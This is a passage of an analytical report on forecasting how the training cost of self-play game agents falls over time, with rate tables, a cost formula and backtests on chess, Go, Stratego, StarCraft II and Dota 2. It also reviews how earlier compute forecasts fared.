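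Self-play is well suited to automated research because an AI system can change the training code, run a short experiment and measure the result in matches, without waiting for a person to judge it. The language-model contest has the same advantages, but its records still show no clear acceleration. The evidence therefore justifies using a faster rate in the high case but not as the central estimate.

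### Three rates for self-play

The rates below are for reaching a fixed strength that some program has already achieved. They cover only reductions in the number of operations, so gains from cheaper chips, better utilisation and faster game code are additional.

| Case | Training compute halves every | Fall per year | Ten-year saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 months | 19% | 8-fold |
| Middle | 20 months | 34% | 64-fold |
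| High | 12 months | 50% | About 1,000-fold |

The low rate is close to the gain from model recipes alone in small language models and within the range that Grace's review implies. It suits a game that few researchers still work on, or a starting program that is already very efficient.

The middle rate matches the chess comparison after a plausible correction for playing strength, and is close to Stockfish's past rate of progress. It is slower than the rate for image recognition, partly because AlphaZero already used some of the techniques behind the faster progress there. Over the next decade, help from AI systems could speed up progress, while diminishing returns and falling interest could slow it down. Neither effect has been measured well enough to justify changing the estimate.

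The high rate is 1.4 to 2 times the middle rate, the range between METR's estimate with other companies' models and its main estimate for Anthropic. This shortens the halving time to between 10 and 14 months. A thousandfold saving would require that pace to last the whole decade and apply to games as well as language models.

The more efficient the starting program, the less room there is for the high rate to continue. Braun's chess program learned from the equivalent of about two million full games. With the same network and search, a further thousandfold saving would require it to reach the same strength from random play in 2,000 games, a fifth of the number a person could play in 10,000 hours. Smaller networks and shallower searches could provide part of the saving, but the high rate is much easier to believe for an inefficient first success than for a program that already costs only $43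 to train.

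## Building a ten-year forecast and testing it on the past

You can forecast the cost of a training run ten years ahead by dividing its cost today by the expected gains from cheaper computing and better algorithms. The arithmetic takes a few lines, but it is harder to write a question with a definite answer and to judge how far wrong the result could be.

### A question that someone can settle

"What will it cost to train a superhuman Go program in 2036?" has many right answers. A better version names the game, the strength, the hardware accounting and the date:

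*By 31 December 2036, what will be the lowest published cost of a training run that starts from random play and produces a Go agent scoring at least 50% over 400 games against KataGo's final network of 2019, with both sides running 800 simulations a move? Count all GPUs and CPUs at public rental prices, in 2026 dollars.*

The reference opponent has to stay playable for ten years. DeepNash's code stopped working within about three years of its results, and OpenAI shut down OpenAI Five in 2019, so neither could serve as the opponent.

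The question also has to define what counts as training. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had AI coding agents write StarCraft II programs that play without calling a language model. Programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote in three sessions won 16, 12 and 5 of 16 games against the game's strongest built-in opponent, which cheats. If the question had asked for the lowest compute cost of producing an agent that beats that opponent, the answer might now be for an agent made without self-play.

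Beating built-in opponents is a weak test. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) first trained a StarCraft II agent to imitate human games. Before any self-play, it won over 90% of its games on familiar maps against the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. Self-play then added about 1,500 Elo.

A forecast of the lowest published cost is easy to check, but that cost changes only when someone publishes a cheaper run. The forecast could instead be of what a competent team would have to pay to train the agent. That amount can fall even if nobody trains the agent, but checking the forecast then takes expert judgement.

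### From $3 million to a range

Suppose a run costs $3 million today. With Moore's law alone, at a two-year doubling, it costs $3,000,000 ÷ 2⁵, or about $94,000, after ten years. Adding algorithmic progress gives

future cost = cost today ÷ (2^(t ÷ T_h) × 2^(t ÷ T_a)),

where t is the time ahead, T_h is the time in which the price of computing halves and T_a is the time in which the compute requirement halves. If the price halves every 2.5 years and the compute every 16 months, the two factors are 16 and 181. Together they cut the cost by a factor of 2,900, to about $1,000.

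The 16-month halving time comes from image recognition. The middle value chosen for self-play is 20 months, which leaves a cost of $2,900. If prices also halve every 2.5 years (30 months), the total cost halves once a year, because the rates add: 1 ÷ 30 months + 1 ÷ 20 months = 1 ÷ 12 months.

| Case | Price halves every | Compute halves every | Ten-year saving | $3 million becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
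| Moore's law alone | 2 years | No change | 32-fold | $94,000 |
| Low | 3.5 years | 40 months | 58-fold | $52,000 |
| Middle | 2.5 years | 20 months | 1,000-fold | $2,900 |
| Image-recognition rate | 2.5 years | 16 months | 2,900-fold | $1,000 |
| High | 2 years | 12 months | 33,000-fold | $92 |

The forecast counts one-time savings separately. If the starting run used its chips at 10% of their peak speed and a later one could reach 30%, the middle result falls to about $980.

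The low and high cases assume that hardware and algorithms both improve less than in the middle case or both improve more. A less crude way to combine the uncertainties is to count how many times the cost halves. The middle case has four halvings from hardware, with a range of 2.9 to 5, and six from algorithms, with a range of 3 to 10. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The total could then be 3.2 halvings fewer or 4.1 more than in the middle case, which gives a cost range of $170 to $27,000. If the starting cost could also be wrong by a factor of three either way, the range widens to about $140 to $35,000.

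Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the algorithmic rate, so better data on chip prices would narrow it only a little. The errors may also be correlated, because a slump in AI investment could slow both chip development and research. That correlation would make the extreme cases more likely.

### What an earlier forecaster would have predicted

The middle rates were chosen partly to fit the chess record, so testing them on chess proves little. A fairer test uses what was known in 2017. Grace's 2013 review implies that the compute requirement halves every two to four years. The 2017 forecast below uses a halving time of three years, along with Moore's law for hardware.

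| Game | Period | What the saving covers | 2017 forecast | Middle rates | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, AlphaZero to Braun's program | 105 months | Cost | 160-fold | 430-fold | 7,000-fold |
| Go, AlphaZero replications to KataGo | At most 24 months | Compute | 1.6-fold | 2.3-fold | About 10-fold |
| Stratego, DeepNash to Ataraxos | 37 months | Cost | 6-fold | 8-fold | 375- to 560-fold |

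For chess, the 2017 forecaster would have started from AlphaZero's $300,000 and predicted a cost of about $1,900 by September 2026, or $7,700 with the slower hardware trend that AI Impacts had found, but Braun paid $43. A forecaster in early 2019 who applied KataGo's tenfold saving to chess as a one-time gain would have predicted about $360, still about eight times what Braun paid.

Two adjustments bring the measured figure of 7,000 much closer to the 430 that the middle rates give. AlphaZero was probably stronger than Braun's program, and may have passed that program's level a quarter of the way through training. Braun also used consumer cards, which give about five times as much computing per dollar as data-centre chips. Dividing 7,000 by four and then by five gives 350.

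A forecast for Go made in 2019 can't be checked, because no one has measured how much compute it now takes to reach KataGo's 2019 level from scratch.

Stratego had no program of this strength in 2017 or 2019, so a forecaster would have had to wait for DeepNash in 2022. Allowing for a tenfold early saving after a first success would have raised the middle forecast to an 85-fold saving. The measured saving was still four to seven times larger.

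All three forecasts underestimated the fall in training compute. However, these games are in the table because someone trained an agent with little compute and published the details. StarCraft II and Dota 2 had equally famous agents, so they are a better test of whether training compute always falls sharply after a famous agent appears.

### Has anyone repeated AlphaStar?

At an assumed $8 an hour for each of its 384 TPU boards, AlphaStar's final league cost about $3.2 million. Its CPUs add about $0.6 million at the rate used earlier for Pluribus. At the middle rates, that total would fall to about $30,000 after seven years.

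AlphaStar played all three of StarCraft's races, saw the map through a camera view as people do, and reached Grandmaster, the top league, under conditions DeepMind calls professionally approved. The three closest published attempts each trained for one race on one map.

| Agent | Race | Scale of training | Days | Results against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCC (2020) | Terran | 1,000 games at a time per agent, against AlphaStar's 16,000 | 58 | Beat two professionals 2–0 |
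| TStarBot-X (2020) | Zerg | 144 V100 GPUs and 13,440 CPU cores in total | 57 | Beat two Grandmasters, 7–0 and 4–1 |
| ROA-Star (2023) | Protoss | 256 V100 GPUs and 18,400 CPU cores in total | 50 | Won 32 of 60 games against three professionals |

SCC is the strongest evidence for a large saving. Wang and colleagues estimate the saving at about a factor of ten and report that each agent played 30 years of StarCraft, compared with 200 for AlphaStar. The 200 years probably refers to the preliminary AlphaStar. The final version's learner processed 50,000 steps a second for 44 days, while SCC's processed about 800 a second for 58 days, so AlphaStar's processed nearly 50 times as many steps in total. But SCC read the game's data directly and had no fixed limit on how fast it could act, averaging about 400 actions a minute by the end. Its professional opponents also played only two games each,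 which gave them little chance to find weaknesses.

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) first tried to copy AlphaStar's method at a thirtieth of its learning speed. The copy kept improving but settled on one of two early attacks within days. They got past this by adding new kinds of training opponent and hand-written rules about which buildings and units to produce. A method that works at full scale can therefore fail at a smaller one, so dividing AlphaStar's training compute by 30 doesn't give the compute needed to train a weaker AlphaStar.

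ROA-Star comes closest to a repeat. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues gave the league's opponents specific strategies to practise and trained the agents to predict what the enemy was building. After ten days on the same hardware, ROA-Star's main agent won at least 44% of its games against every opponent in the two leagues, while the team's copy of AlphaStar won 1% against its toughest opponent.

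The professionals could study replays between games, and ROA-Star's win rate fell as they learned, but it still won at least half of its 20 games against each of them. It also won three of five games against herO, then ranked second in the world among Protoss players. ROA-Star's speed was limited to human-like levels.

Huang and colleagues claim "orders of magnitude less resources than AlphaStar", but the saving calculated from their own figures is much smaller. Each ROA-Star agent trained on 64 V100s with a combined peak of about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, while each AlphaStar agent used 32 TPU boards with a combined peak of 13 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Both systems used four agents per race. Over the full training periods, AlphaStar's training for one race therefore used about 1.5 times as much chip capacity as ROA-Star's training. AlphaStar's main agent learned from 1.9 × 10¹¹ steps, 4.3 times as many as the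 4.4 × 10¹⁰ for ROA-Star's. At the middle rate, the predicted compute saving over those four years is 5.5-fold. ROA-Star may have passed AlphaStar's level before its training ended, so the saving at equal strength could be larger.

Repeating ROA-Star's run on H100s at September 2026 prices would cost about $130,000 for the GPUs, if they were used as efficiently as the V100s, and about $260,000 for the CPUs at the Pluribus rate. The total is about 13 times the $30,000 forecast, and it covers only one race and one map. The CPU cost, which is the larger part, is hard to reduce because StarCraft II runs on CPUs and outsiders don't have its source code.

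Later work hasn't closed the gap:

- SourcePulse's *DI-star* describes an open-source project with downloadable StarCraft II agents of Grandmaster level. Anyone can use them, but downloading a trained agent doesn't repeat its training.
- Liu, Pang and colleagues, in *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, trained an agent on one machine with four GPUs, but used a small map and restricted units and tested it against built-in opponents.
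- Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Bridge*, still consider reproducing AlphaStar infeasible for most researchers. They built a small combat and navigation task instead, without bases, resources or hidden enemies.

A league may turn out to be unnecessary. Straka and colleagues reached the top of the Generals.io rankings with an agent that trained only against its current self. But Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II, for which Wang and colleagues found ordinary self-play insufficient.

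### Dota 2

OpenAI's Rerun is the only known full-strength repeat of OpenAI Five. At Google's 2018 rental rate, Rerun's updates would have cost about $400,000, and the whole run about $1.3 million. At the forecast's middle rates, the same run would cost roughly $7,000 today.

No outside team appears to have tried to reproduce the original run. According to Han and colleagues, that run used 172,800 CPU cores in addition to its GPUs. An outside team would also have to rebuild the training system and keep up with changes to the game, and it would get little credit for repeating the result.

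Hardly anyone has tried to reduce the compute these runs need, so the missing repeats don't prove that it has stayed high. They do show that an estimate of the compute a run could need is a poor predictor of what someone will publish. ROA-Star is more informative, because a capable team seriously tried to reduce the compute and achieved a modest saving. For complex games with slow, closed simulators, the low case is therefore a safer starting point than the middle one.

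### How three published forecasts fared

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that compute for the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. It warned against being confident that the trend would stop soon, but said cost would eventually limit it. Brockman went further and told a congressional hearing that OpenAI expected the trend to last another five years.

Carey replied for AI Impacts by estimating when this growth would become unaffordable. With compute growing tenfold a year and its price falling much more slowly, the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from $10 million, it would reach $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years. It would reach $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five to six years. Chips 1,000 times cheaper than expected would extend the trend by only three to four years.

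Epoch AI estimated that the most expensive training run it found up to mid-2022, for Google's language model Minerva, cost $3.27 million. Using the same method, it estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million. If costs had followed the trend for the nearly five years between them, Minerva would have cost $4–24 billion. Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, and had said it might end before reaching the spending limits, but it ended with spending at about a thousandth of those limits or less.

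Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy depended on the same two rates as a self-play forecast. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years and the compute requirement every two to three years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra started from evidence that the compute requirement had halved every 16 months in image recognition and every 13 months in mixed-integer programming. Cotra chose a slower rate because those fields had clear tests that many researchers could work on directly, while nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative system.

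Later studies of language models found a halving time of about eight months. Over ten years, using eight months instead of 2.5 years changes the result by a factor of about 2,000. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a verdict that this error, together with smaller ones in the same direction, was "enough to throw off the estimate entirely".

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved the forecast earlier, to a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility of training on shorter tasks, and surprisingly fast progress.

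If the price of compute and the amount needed both halve every 2.5 years, the $3 million run would cost about $12,000 in ten years, four times the middle forecast. Cotra's reason for caution applies less to games, because researchers can measure progress directly through matches, although it applies more to games that few researchers work on, as StarCraft II shows.

### Four common errors

Forecasters who count a gain twice have usually mismatched their dates. AlphaZero's chess run cost about $300,000 at 2018 prices. An H100 in September 2026 gave 11 times as much computing per dollar, so the same run would cost about $27,000. A forecaster who then applies the price trend since 2018 to the $27,000 counts the same 11-fold gain again and gets an estimate of about $2,500.

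Forecasters can mistake a one-time engineering gain for an annual rate of improvement if it arrives within a year. Suppose a faster simulator cuts the cost of a $3 million training run to one-fifth. Repeating that gain every year for ten years would bring the cost down to 31 cents. Counting it once gives $600,000, before any gains from hardware and algorithms.

A forecaster can also easily choose only games for which someone has reduced the compute needed to train an agent. To avoid this, the forecaster can first list the landmark agents of a given year, then look for later versions of each that took less compute to train. A list made in 2019 would include AlphaZero, OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Pluribus. Agents with no such successor stay on the list, with a note that nobody has yet demonstrated a saving.

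Repeating a result takes less compute than achieving it for the first time. Berner and colleagues write that they could not have trained Rerun without the lessons of the ten months before it. Training OpenAI Five up to its match against the world champions, and then training Rerun, took 6.1 times as much compute as Rerun alone. If a new project needs the same ratio of total compute to final run, a project with a $2,900 final run would spend about $18,000 on compute, plus staff costs. If nobody has reached the target strength before, the forecaster has to estimate the starting cost from a scaling law.

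### Why total spending can rise while costs fall

When a given strength becomes cheaper to reach, developers can spend less or train stronger agents. Suppose the cost of any given strength halves every year and a team wants its agent to gain 200 Elo a year. At the slope measured for Connect Four, that gain takes eight times as much compute, so the team's spending quadruples each year. In Hex, it takes 2.5 times as much compute, so spending rises by about a quarter a year.

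The same thing happened across machine learning. Epoch AI estimated that spending on the final training run roughly tripled every year between 2009 and 2022 across 124 notable systems. Over the same period, developers increased their compute about fivefold a year, while the computing a dollar could buy grew by only about a third a year. Among the largest runs since 2015, costs grew more slowly, by about 60% a year.

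Epoch AI also projected that the most expensive run would pass 1% of US GDP in 2032 if spending kept tripling. Its best guess, which assumed slower growth, was 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062.

The largest self-play runs have not grown in the same way. The largest known ones date from 2017 to 2019, and the biggest budgets have since gone to language models. But total compute hasn't always fallen when individual runs needed less of it. KataGo's 2019 run used relatively little compute, and volunteers have since contributed 25 times as many games as that run produced to make the program stronger.
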